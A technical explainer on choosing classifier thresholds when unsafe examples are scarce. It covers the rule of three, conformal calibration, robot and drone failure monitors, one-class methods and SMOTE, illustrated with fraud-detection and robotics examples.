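Moving the threshold doesn't fix every boundary. On the credit-card data, Musayev's gradient boosting had an F1 score of 0.589, and tuning the threshold added only 0.057. No threshold gave it 90% precision. With SMOTE and a tuned threshold, its F1 score was 0.842, and it could catch 63% of the fraud at 90% precision. Gradient boosting is usually a strong method, so an engineer has to check how well a model ranks the examples rather than rely on the method's reputation. The classifier that missed nearly all scams also ranked examples poorly.

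Trying thresholds takes almost no computing time, but it requires unsafe cases that the classifier hasn't trained on. Musayev had about 79 frauds for tuning in each of the five rounds on the credit-card data. Even so, the threshold chosen for the random forest averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.13 across rounds.

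## How cautious a boundary can a handful of failures support?

A bank that wants to miss at most 2% of fraud has to find a low enough threshold and then show that it is low enough. Both steps need fraud cases the classifier hasn't trained on. The number of those cases limits how low a miss rate the bank can promise, however good its classifier is.

### What a perfect test result shows

Suppose a classifier catches all 30 frauds in a test. A classifier that misses 10% of fraud would still have a 4% chance of doing that, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. In general, the chance of no misses among *n* failures is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, where *m* is the true miss rate. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *m* gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate, which for *n* above about 30 is close to

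*m* = 3/*n*.

The bound is therefore about 10% for 30 failures and about 1% for 300. A single miss among the 30 would raise the 10% bound to about 15%. Only failures count towards *n*, so if 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a bank would need about 300,000 random payments to get 300 frauds.

This *rule of three* is well known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

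The bound describes the worst case that fits the data, so it makes a poor estimate. If one classifier catches 30 frauds out of 30 and another catches 300 out of 300, their bounds differ tenfold, but the first may be just as good. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such deliberately pessimistic figures can backfire when used in later calculations, such as weighing costs. It recommends starting from what is already known about the risk, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can disagree. After 30 catches in a row, two common neutral assumptions give average miss rates of 3.1% and 1.6%.

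### Setting the threshold from ranked failures

The bank can also choose the miss rate first and let the held-out frauds determine the threshold. This is *conformal calibration*. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use it in this form:

1. Train the classifier and make no further changes to it.
2. Score *n* unsafe cases that it hasn't trained on, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
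3. Choose a miss rate *d*, calculate *d* × (*n* + 1) and round down to get *k*.
4. Take the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every case that scores at or above it.

If a new unsafe case comes from the same source as the other *n*, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. The classifier misses it only if its score lands in one of the lowest *k* places, which happens with probability *k*/(*n* + 1), at most *d*. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the classifier.

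It does need *k* to be at least 1, so *n* must be at least 1/*d* − 1. A 2% guarantee requires 49 failures, and a 1% guarantee requires 99. With exactly the minimum number of failures, the threshold is the lowest score of any known failure.

A designer who wants more than this has to pay for it in false alarms. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to robot warnings and proved that a rule based only on rankings can't promise a miss rate of *d* with a false alarm rate below

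1 − (*n* + 1) × *d*.

Suppose a bank has 49 examples of fraud and promises to miss no more than 1% of fraud on average. It could keep that promise by tossing a coin for every payment. On heads, it flags the payment. On tails, it applies the threshold that misses 2% of fraud on average. This would miss 1% of fraud on average, but it would also flag at least half of the bank's honest customers.

Even when the data can support a promised miss rate, keeping to it may mean many false alarms. Luo and colleagues calibrated a warning for a robot gripper, using software that estimates the chance of a successful grasp. With *d* at 10%, the system missed 10% of failed grasps and flagged 4% of good ones. With *d* at 5%, it missed 5% and flagged 11%. When they replaced the software's estimates with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within its bound, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of good grasps.

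In the bell-curve example with centers at −1 and +1, missing only 2% of unsafe cases puts the boundary at −1.05, where it flags 52% of safe cases. At a prevalence of 1%, that boundary does the least harm only if a miss is about 800 times as bad as a false alarm. Conformal calibration doesn't weigh the harm of misses against that of false alarms, so a boundary that meets its target miss rate can be far too cautious, or too permissive if a miss is even worse than that.

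### The promise is an average

The 2% is an average over all the sets of 49 frauds the bank might have drawn. As *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out, the standard guarantee controls only this average. The bank has just one set, and if its 49 frauds happen to be unusually blatant, even the lowest score among them will be high and the threshold will let through more than 2% of fraud.

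*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the true miss rate varies around the average from draw to draw, following a beta distribution. When the threshold is the lowest of *n* scores, the true miss rate exceeds *m* with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ, the same expression that produces the rule of three. With 49 frauds, the true miss rate will be above 2% in 37% of draws and above 5.9% in 5% of draws.

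| Failures | Threshold | Average miss rate | Miss rate exceeded in one draw in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | lowest score | 2% | 5.9% |
| 99 | 2nd lowest | 2% | 4.7% |
| 499 | 10th lowest | 2% | 3.1% |
| 149 | lowest score | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The last row applies a stricter requirement, that the miss rate be at most 2% in 95% of draws and not just on average. This takes 149 failures, about three times as many. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes guarantees of this kind for engineering software that must give a range for each prediction. It shows that with 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the ranges contain the truth less than 90% of the time in about 46% of draws, and less than 86% of the time in about 10%. The paper's remedy widens the ranges, just as the stricter requirement makes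 a safety boundary more cautious.

Luo and colleagues argue that an average is good enough for a single driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. They concede that it is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. A bank is more like the fleet, since it applies one threshold to every payment. Luo and colleagues also report that miss rates varied little when they reshuffled their driving data, with a variance of 0.0014 at a target of 6%. But that is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half of the target. (Some of this probably comes from having few unsafe cases to test on.)

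### Calibrating on safe examples

Robot designers usually have far more successful runs than failures, and many of them use the successes to set the alarm threshold. They rank the scores of successful runs and put the threshold near the top. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version that uses the highest score from each successful run, which bounds the chance of a false alarm during a new successful run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) lets the threshold vary during a run. Both methods control only the false alarm rate.

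This calculation doesn't use failures, so it puts no limit on misses. In the bell-curve example, a false alarm rate of 2% puts the boundary at +1.05, and the classifier misses 52% of unsafe cases. If the centers were at −2 and +2, the same false alarm rate would give a miss rate of 2.6%. A designer can't tell which case applies without some failures to test on.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions, states that its guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions. It uses experiments to measure how well failures are detected.

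Another option is to require a threshold to meet both a limit on false alarms and a limit on failures not caught early enough. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a procedure that tests candidate thresholds against both limits and returns none if no threshold passes. With only 30 failures, no threshold could pass a test that demanded 95% confidence in a miss rate below 5%, because even catching all 30 would be consistent with a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

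### A warning system built from 25 failures

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) calibrated a warning system for a small drone on as few as 25 failures. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe. The drone's state at that moment (its position, angle and speed) is recorded as an unsafe example. The system scores a new state by its squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance to the nearest safe one, and gives a warning when the score is low.

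Holding out some of the 25 failures for calibration would leave fewer for this comparison. Feldman and colleagues instead score each failure against the other 24 and rank the 25 results. They prove that the guaranteed limit on the miss rate still holds. The system may be more cautious than the guarantee requires, but with 25 failures its average miss rate can't be more than about 8 percentage points below the limit. The lowest limit they can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. When they calibrated other classifiers in the usual way, they had to set aside 10 failures, which made the lowest possible limit 1/11, or 9%. A random forest that gave the two classes equal weight had about the same balance of misses and false alarms as their method, and the other classifiers did worse.

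In Feldman and colleagues' first test, the drone's controller didn't know about four obstacles, and the drone crashed in 52% of flights. With warnings calibrated to a miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights ended in a collision. The researchers repeated the calibration 20 times with new data, and on average the share of flights that crashed without a warning stayed within its bound. In a second test, the system used only camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 videos and stopped 45 of them, and the average miss rate was again below its bound.

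The method also worked on simulated aircraft in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025). Each calibration used 50 unsafe flights, and a warning had to come at least a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeded its limit. The miss rate, averaged over ten calibrations, stayed below the chosen rate.

The drone studies had few failures, but failures weren't rare. They made up 52% of flights in the first test and 22.5% of videos in the second. The promise would still hold if failures were rarer, because it depends only on the unsafe examples. Luo and colleagues checked this by deleting safe examples from their driving data, and the results barely changed. But rarer failures would be harder to collect. If 1% of flights failed, someone would have to watch about 2,500 flights to find 25 failures.

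A looser guarantee is also more acceptable when failures are rare. The chance that a flight fails without a warning is at most *d* times the chance that it fails. If *d* is 10%, this limit is 5% when half of all flights fail, but 0.1% when one in a hundred does. Feldman and colleagues used this relation to choose *d* for their experiments with a real drone. The labeller had flagged 52 of 100 simulated flights, and they wanted unsafe behaviour in at most about 5% of flights, so they set *d* to 9.6%.

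All of this assumes that new failures resemble the old ones, but acting on the warnings can lead to different failures. In simulation, Feldman and colleagues forbade the controller to enter the region that triggers warnings. The crash rate fell only from 52% to 32%, because the drone now crashed near the corners of obstacles, outside the region. Letting the controller fly normally until a warning, and then steering back towards a recorded safe flight, reduced the crash rate to 14%.

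### The price in refused safe actions

Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a safety filter refuses when it has to meet a promised miss rate. They simulated a ball that has to roll through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place. A planner proposes each action, a series of five pushes, and the filter either accepts it or brakes. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

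A neural network called an *encoder* compresses the camera images, together with the ball's position and speed, into a short list of numbers, and the filter uses only those numbers. If the encoder leaves out the block's position, a safe action and a hazard can end up with the same numbers, and the filter has to treat them alike.

To measure this, Mootz and colleagues divide the encoder's outputs and the possible actions into cells of similar cases. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions in the data if it is to refuse every hazard, because it has to refuse everything in any cell that contains one. A filter that refuses only those cells achieves this minimum.

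Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders. The first belongs to the planner's *world model*, a network that learns to predict what happens next, and was trained without safety labels. The second is the same kind of encoder, but it was also trained to predict hazards. The third is a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. They trained the same type of classifier on each encoder and calibrated it on 598 hazards.

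| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused, *d* = 20% | *d* = 2% | *d* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 4% | 30% | 67% |
| Planner's, also trained on hazards | 94–96% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 4% | 16% | 28% |

When the limit on accepted hazards is 20%, the three filters are equally good. They differ only when the limit is strict, because a filter then has to catch the hazards that look most like safe actions. With a 2% limit, all three came close to it, accepting 1.8% to 2.1% of hazards. Guaranteeing the limit in the last column requires at least 499 failures.

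The overlap is less informative about the trained filters than about the simple ones in the proof. With the planner's own encoder, the overlap is at least 96%, yet the trained filter refuses only 30% of safe actions at 2%, because a classifier can separate cases within a cell and may accept a few hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. When Mootz and colleagues doubled the number of cells for the encoder's outputs, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the planner's encoder and to 37% for the safety encoder, which still had by far the lowest overlap.

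More information didn't always help either. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block refused 26% of safe actions at 2%, more than the classifier with the safety encoder. So some of these filters' caution must come from how well the classifier learned, and better training might reduce it.

Refusals matter because a robot that brakes too often doesn't reach its goals. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals that the block left reachable. It reached 39% with the filter on its own encoder, 32% with the second and 72% with the safety encoder. But with the safety encoder, 6% of all runs ended against a wall, compared with 1% or less for the other two filters. The conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these runs, because the calibration data came from random actions, not the planner's.

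Hazards made up 16.8% of the actions in the data, so this experiment doesn't show how a filter behaves after training on very few failures. The filters also look better at this prevalence than they would if hazards were rarer. At 16.8%, more than half of the refusals by the filter with the safety encoder would be justified, but if hazards made up 0.1% of actions and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% would be.

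### One kind of failure can hide in the average

A limit on the overall miss rate doesn't ensure that each kind of failure stays within the same limit. If the overall miss rate is at most *d*, the miss rate for a kind that makes up a share *f* of all failures can be as high as *d*/*f*. In the earlier example, scams were 2% of fraud, so a bank could miss every scam and still keep a promise to miss at most 2% of fraud.

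Something similar happened in the maze. The filter on the planner's own encoder accepted only 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those that the block caused. Mootz and colleagues confirmed the reason with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action a hazard in one scene and safe in the other. This filter never distinguished the two scenes, refusing the action in both for 484 pairs and accepting it in both for 116. The filter with the safety encoder distinguished 86% of the pairs and accepted only 2.9% of the block hazards.

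The bank could calibrate separately for each kind of fraud, but it would then need 49 scams to promise a 2% miss rate for scams. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects in patients of a particular age or sex. For very small groups, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/*n*. If a test contains three scams and the classifier catches them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for scams is 63%.

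Suppose the bank does find 49 scams. It doesn't know in advance whether a new payment is a scam, so it has to use the lower of its two thresholds for every payment. With the earlier classifier, which can't tell scams from honest payments, it would flag about 98% of honest payments. Conformal calibration, like margin rebalancing, moves the boundary but can't improve how the classifier ranks payments.

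A threshold can't be calibrated for a kind of failure that is missing from the data. Feldman and colleagues tested this by calibrating a threshold for a 5% miss rate on 25 failures from drones that started in one half of a room. As more of the test flights started in the other half and met different obstacles, the miss rate climbed well above 5%. When a quarter of the collected failures came from the other half, the miss rate stayed near 5% regardless of how many test flights started there. If a fifth of all failures belong to a missing kind, and the system misses all of those and 5% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 24%.

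## Can a boundary be drawn from safe examples alone?

A bank could also detect fraud without examples of it, by learning what honest payments look like and flagging whatever doesn't fit. *One-class methods* work this way. They learn the region where safe examples lie and treat everything outside it as unsafe, so they can catch kinds of fraud that nobody has recognized yet. But safe examples only show where safe cases are common. The engineer has to choose how far beyond them to put the boundary, and the right distance depends on unsafe cases the engineer hasn't seen.

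### Enclosing the safe examples

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, put a sphere around the training examples and make it as small as possible while still holding most of them. With one feature the sphere is an interval, and with two it is a circle. For a sphere with radius *R*, the method minimizes

*R*² + (1 / (*νn*)) × (sum of slacks)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is a setting between 0 and 1. An example inside the sphere has a slack of zero. For an example outside, the slack is its squared distance from the center minus *R*².

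Increasing *R*² by one unit adds 1 to the objective and subtracts 1/(*νn*) for each example outside the sphere, so enlarging the sphere lowers the objective as long as more than *νn* examples are outside. At the best radius, at most a share *ν* of the training examples lies outside, and at least a share *ν* lies outside or exactly on the boundary. With 1,000 honest payments and a *ν* of 5%, at most 50 payments are outside. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) gives the same two bounds.

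The *one-class support vector machine*, which Schölkopf and colleagues (2001) proposed in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, takes a different route to much the same result. It uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two cases are, and gives each case a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Cases with a sum below a threshold *ρ* fall outside the region. (A high sum means that a case looks safe, the reverse of the scores used so far.) Training minimizes

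|*w*|² / 2 − *ρ* + (1 / (*νn*)) × (sum of slacks)

where *w* is the weight vector and an example's slack is the amount by which its sum falls short of *ρ*. The first term keeps the boundary smooth. Raising *ρ* by one unit gains 1 and costs 1/(*νn*) for each example below it, so *ν* has the same meaning as before. Tax and Duin's method also works with kernels, and with the most common one, the Gaussian kernel, the two methods draw the same boundary.

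The kernel's width is a second setting. A narrow kernel produces a small separate region around each example, while a wide one produces a single smooth region that may include a lot of empty space. Tax and Duin (2001) explained why the width is hard to choose. In ordinary classification, examples of both classes constrain the boundary from both sides. A one-class method has examples on only one side, so it is hard to determine how tightly the boundary should fit in each direction.

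In *Adaptive kernel-density approach for imbalanced binary classification*, Nishimura, Sakumura and Ikeda (2025) applied a one-class support vector machine to data whose common class filled two small, separate regions. It merged them into one region that included space where the class never occurred. If the common class represented safe examples, a failure in that space would be classified as safe.

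### The same boundary for different failures

In the first bell-curve example, safe readings have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. With plenty of data, Tax and Duin's method without a kernel puts an interval around −1 that excludes a share *ν* of the safe readings. The table shows the upper end of that interval and the miss rate for two kinds of failure, whose readings also have a standard deviation of 1.

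| *ν* (also the false alarm rate) | Upper boundary | Miss rate, failures centered on +1 | Miss rate, failures centered on +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.96 | 48% | 2% |
| 1% | 1.58 | 72% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 2.29 | 90% | 24% |

The method never uses unsafe examples, so it draws the same boundary for both kinds of failure. Suppose that 1% of cases are unsafe and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The least harmful boundary is then at 0 for failures centered on +1 and at 1 for failures centered on +3. A *ν* of 5% is almost exactly right for the second kind and much too permissive for the first. For the first, the engineer would have to set *ν* to 32%, but could not learn this from safe examples.

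With *ν* at 5%, the method also flags the 2.5% of safe cases with readings below the interval's lower end, −2.96, although such low readings are even less likely to be failures than typical ones. Half of its false alarms therefore prevent almost no misses. A classifier trained on both classes would have learned not to flag low readings. The one-class boundary can be too cautious on one side and too permissive on the other compared with the least harmful boundary, and changing *ν* to correct one error makes the other worse.

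### Why more features lead to more misses

A one-class method has to guard against deviations in every direction. This gets harder as features are added, even if they are unrelated to failure.

Suppose honest payments have several independent readings, each centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and fraud raises one of them by 4. As in the stolen-card example, a classifier that uses only that reading can keep both error rates at 2.3%. The table shows the results for a sphere with the same false alarm rate.

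| Number of readings | Miss rate of the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 100 | 81% |

Fraud adds 16 to a payment's average squared distance from the center. With two readings, the average for honest payments is only 2, so fraud stands out. With 100 readings, the average is 100 with a standard deviation of 14, so an extra 16 is barely noticeable. At this false alarm rate, the boundary is far more permissive than a well-informed classifier's. Setting *ν* higher would catch more fraud but flag many more honest customers.

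### Letting a network choose the features

Camera images have thousands of raw features, so engineers usually train a neural network to reduce them to a few useful ones. *Deep SVDD*, a method from 2018, trains the network and the sphere together. The network turns each case into a short list of numbers, and training moves the lists for safe examples closer to a fixed center. A case's score is the squared distance from its list to the center.

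One version, called soft-boundary, keeps Tax and Duin's objective, including its radius and *ν*. According to *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), training recalculates the radius at each step so that a share *ν* of the training examples lies outside. A simpler version drops the radius and *ν* and minimizes the average distance. This version doesn't produce a boundary, so the engineer has to choose a threshold afterwards, as *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) points out.

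A network can get a perfect score on its training objective by giving every input the same output, equal to the center, but it then can't detect anything. The older methods avoid this problem, called *collapse*. Designers try to prevent it by restricting the network. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) describes one such restriction, which is to leave out the constant terms that would let the network ignore its input.

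A partial collapse is harder to notice. The objective rewards the network for removing differences between safe examples, but not for keeping the differences that separate safe cases from failures. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the planner's encoder dropped the position of the block, and a network trained only on safe examples can lose such a detail in the same way. Whatever the threshold, its boundary then accepts more of the failures that differ from safe cases in that detail than a boundary based on better features would.

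The sphere can also fit the safe cases poorly. *Restricted Generative Projection* shows an example where the safe cases fill only part of the learned sphere, leaving a large empty space where failures would pass as safe. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) concludes that deep methods are more flexible but leave the basic principle of a one-class boundary unchanged. When training goes well, they improve the features, but they add no information about failures.

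### Failures hidden among the safe examples

The safe training data may contain failures that nobody labelled. Slack gives some protection, because the sphere doesn't have to enclose every odd example. But *ν* limits how many examples can fall outside the sphere. Hidden failures use up some of that allowance, leaving less for unusual safe cases, so the boundary moves outwards to include more of them.

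Suppose *ν* is 5%, failures are centered on +3 as in the earlier table, and the center of the interval stays at −1. With clean training data, the miss rate is 2%. It rises to 3% if 2% of the training examples are hidden failures, to 11% if 5% are, and to 50% if 10% are. In the last case, the interval leaves out only 5% of the training examples, so it has to include half of the hidden failures.

Unlabelled fraud is so rare, at about 0.03% of payments in the earlier audit example, that it hardly moves a spherical boundary. A method that uses a narrow kernel or a flexible network is more vulnerable. If the same unreported scam occurs many times, its cases form a cluster, and the method may draw a safe region around them. Unlabelled failures are also a bigger problem in robotics when an engineer records a robot that often fails and doesn't check which runs succeeded.

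### Adding a few known failures

An engineer who has some examples of failures can add them to a one-class method. Tax and Duin allowed for this by using unsafe examples to tighten the sphere. *Deep SAD* does the same for Deep SVDD, with an extra term that pushes known failures away from the center. These methods are often called semi-supervised.

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) tested whether training a detector on one kind of anomaly helps it detect others. The data were photographs of clothing, satellite data and recordings of radio signals, some from misuse of the airwaves. In each test, one category was normal, a second supplied the known anomalies, and the rest were kinds of anomaly the detector had never seen. The paper compared methods trained only on normal data with versions that also used the known anomalies. Every detector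 had the same target false alarm rate, so the differences between them come from how well they ranked cases, not from their thresholds.

The results depended on how closely the known anomalies resembled normal data. Ye and colleagues added one kind of radio misuse that looked much like normal use to the training data. The share detected then rose from almost zero to over 93%, both for that kind and for a similar one, but detection of two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%. In the clothing data, tops were normal and shirts were the known anomaly. Adding shirts to the training data improved detection of pullovers but often reduced detection of items unlike shirts, such as boots.

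When the known anomalies looked very different from normal data, the side effects were small. Training on sneakers instead of shirts raised detection of sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and left the other categories about the same. Training on both shirts and sneakers helped with most categories but made trousers harder to detect, regardless of which had more weight.

Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data change the scores more. Engineers would most like to add failures that look almost safe, because a one-class method misses those most often. If the suggestion is right, those failures also carry the greatest risk of making the detector more permissive towards everything else.

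An ordinary two-class classifier can have the same problem. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) describes a test with colored digits, where red digits and the digit one were normal. A classifier that used a broad set of other images as stand-in anomalies had an AUC of 0.98. Another was trained on true anomalies, but its selection was too narrow (only the blue ones), and it had an AUC of 0.75.

### Robot monitors trained only on successes

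One-class methods suit robots that learn by imitating people, because nearly all the demonstrations are successful, while a single task can fail in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* presents *FAIL-Detect*, a March 2025 system that monitors such a robot and raises an alarm when a run no longer looks like a success.

Its developers tried nine scores. The most consistent came from a network that learns to convert the robot's camera features and joint positions into random noise of a standard size. Familiar observations produce noise of about that size, while unfamiliar ones tend to produce larger values. The second-best was *random network distillation*, where one network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on successful runs. The copy tends to be poor on inputs unlike its training data, so the copying error measures novelty.

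The threshold changes during a run because scores normally rise and fall as a task progresses. Some of the successful runs are used to calculate the average score at each moment. The others are used to measure the furthest each run strays from that average, and the threshold is set so that about 95% of them stay below it throughout. Under conformal calibration, a new successful run under the same conditions has at most a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

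The tests covered four simulated tasks, including moving a can and hanging a tool, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers moved the camera 10 centimetres mid-run, crumpled the towel, or replaced it with one of a different color. When the best score was used for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat high because an engineer would have to choose a score in advance. If the false alarm rate had been exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean the system missed 43% of failures.

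On the real robot, thresholds set in familiar conditions sometimes worked very badly in unfamiliar ones, where most scores triggered alarms on nearly every run, successful or not. The developers note that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Thresholds based on successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first. The scores could also fail to reflect important details. At times they depended mainly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and very little on the camera images.

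*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, from October 2025, tries to separate harmless novelty from failure. Its system, *FIPER*, combines two scores. The first is random network distillation applied to the robot's observations. The second measures how undecided the robot is, by sampling many possible next movements and checking how widely they scatter. This score stays fairly low when the movements form clear options, such as half passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and is high when they are spread everywhere. FIPER adds up each score over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

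The researchers calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real tasks. They compared it with several other methods, including their own version of FAIL-Detect's best score.

| Task | FIPER: misses | FIPER: false alarms | FAIL-Detect's score: misses | FAIL-Detect's score: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 25% | 43% | 43% | 23% |
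| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 16% | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 2% | 56% | 83% | 7% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0% | 30% | 46% | 24% |
| Pushing a chair | 0% | 7% | 0% | 17% |
| Average | 8% | 35% | 45% | 16% |

Much of the difference in misses comes from the thresholds. The FIPER results in the table use a sensitive type of threshold with no guaranteed limit on false alarms. With a type that has a guaranteed limit, FIPER missed 28% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 16%. At the same false alarm rate, FAIL-Detect's score missed 45%, so FIPER still ranked runs better, but by less than the table suggests. The researchers aimed for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The actual rate was higher at least partly because most test runs took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

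The perfect results on the real tasks are based on few failures. The rope test had 20 runs, 10 of them failures, and catching all 10 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 26%.

Requiring both scores to be high made a large difference. When either score could trigger an alarm, the system with the sensitive thresholds caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. A simpler method, which measured only how far an observation was from familiar ones, caught 99% of failures and flagged 76% of successful runs. Many runs that looked unfamiliar still succeeded, so a boundary around the familiar situations was far too cautious to be practical.

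Even FIPER would be hard to use on a reliable robot. If the robot failed in 10 of 1,000 runs, a detector with error rates like those in the table would catch about nine of the failures and interrupt almost 350 successful runs. Both teams' results show that detection without failure data is possible, but neither team compared its system with a detector trained on failures, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost without that data.

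### When to start training on failures

With no failures at all, a one-class method is the only choice, and it comes with no promise about misses.

The first few failures are usually more useful for testing than for training. The engineer can use them to check whether the boundary is roughly in the right place and, with enough of them, to set a conformal threshold. This doesn't change the ranking, so it avoids the side effects that Ye and colleagues found.

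An engineer who has enough failures to train a classifier can keep using the one-class method too. The bank in the earlier example has two readings for each payment. Stolen-card fraud raises one, and scams, which are 2% of fraud, raise the other. Suppose the bank has examples of stolen-card fraud only. Each option in the table flags at most 2.3% of honest payments. The last option flags a payment if either method does, and each method is allowed half of the permitted false alarms.

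| Method | Stolen-card fraud missed | Scams missed | All fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on stolen-card fraud | 2.3% | 98% | 4.2% |
| One-class sphere | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Either of the two | 4% | 12% | 4.3% |

Adding the sphere to the classifier barely changes the overall miss rate, but it lets the bank catch 88% of a kind of fraud it has never seen. If the bank could use only one method, the sphere would be better once scams made up more than about 6% of fraud. The sphere is weaker with more readings, and this break-even share rises to about 30% with ten readings and 83% with 100. These figures assume the classifier has found the right reading to watch, which takes more examples when there are more readings to choose from.

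The bank can't measure how much fraud is of kinds it has never seen, but it can estimate how well a classifier would detect them. It can leave one known kind of fraud out of the training data, test the classifier on that kind, and repeat this for each known kind. If the classifier catches less of the left-out fraud than a one-class method with the same false alarm rate, its training examples are still too narrow for it to work alone. If it catches at least as much of every kind, the one-class method is probably adding little besides false alarms.

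How spread out each class is also matters. In tests on artificial data, Nishimura and colleagues found that most classifiers became less accurate as the rare class became rarer. The one-class support vector machine became more accurate, but only when the common class was compact and the rare class could be anywhere else. When the rare class was compact and the common class was spread out, it produced the worst boundaries of all the methods. Data from a machine that always repeats the same movement resemble the first case. Card payments resemble the second when honest customers buy many different things and most fraud follows a few patterns, so a bank in that position has reason to switch to a two-class classifier early.

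## Can synthetic unsafe examples fill the gap?

An engineer with only a few recorded failures can generate synthetic ones to train a two-class classifier. A program can blend recorded failures, use unrelated data, disturb safe behaviour until it becomes unsafe, or write harmful messages. These examples help if they lie where real failures will occur. The engineer rarely knows where that is, so each method relies on an assumption about unseen failures, and the boundary depends on that assumption.

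### Blending known failures

The best-known method is SMOTE, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in *SMOTE* (2002). It makes each new example in four steps:

1. Take a known failure, *x*ᵢ.
2. Find its five nearest neighbours among the other known failures.
3. Pick one of them, *x*ⱼ, at random.
4. Choose a random point on the line between the two and label it unsafe.

As a formula,

*x*_new = *x*ᵢ + *λ* × (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

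where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the two failures are at (6, 4) and (4, 3). A *λ* of 0.5 puts the new example at (5, 3.5), and a *λ* of 0.25 puts it at (5.5, 3.75). The pseudocode in the paper differs slightly from the text. It draws a new *λ* for each feature, so the point can land anywhere in the rectangle that has the two failures at opposite corners.

Chawla and colleagues wanted to improve on simply copying failures. A decision tree trained on many copies of one failure tends to draw a tight box around it. Points spread between several failures tend to make the tree draw one larger box, which is more likely to contain the next failure.

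But SMOTE only adds points between existing failures. In the earlier example with 1,000 safe readings and 10 unsafe ones, the lowest unsafe reading was at 2.46 on average, and a support vector machine put the boundary at 0.85. SMOTE can't add an unsafe reading below the lowest one, so the boundary stays at 0.85. SMOTE also leaves the boundary of a linear support vector machine unchanged with any number of features, as long as the machine separates the training data perfectly and each new point lies on a line between two failures. The boundary depends only on the examples of each class closest to it, and a point between two failures is never closer to it than both of them.

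*Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) proves that the density of SMOTE's synthetic points falls to zero at the edge of the unsafe region, even if real failures are common right up to that edge. The affected zone is small when SMOTE uses five neighbours and has plenty of data. Using more neighbours makes the synthetic points more varied but widens the zone.

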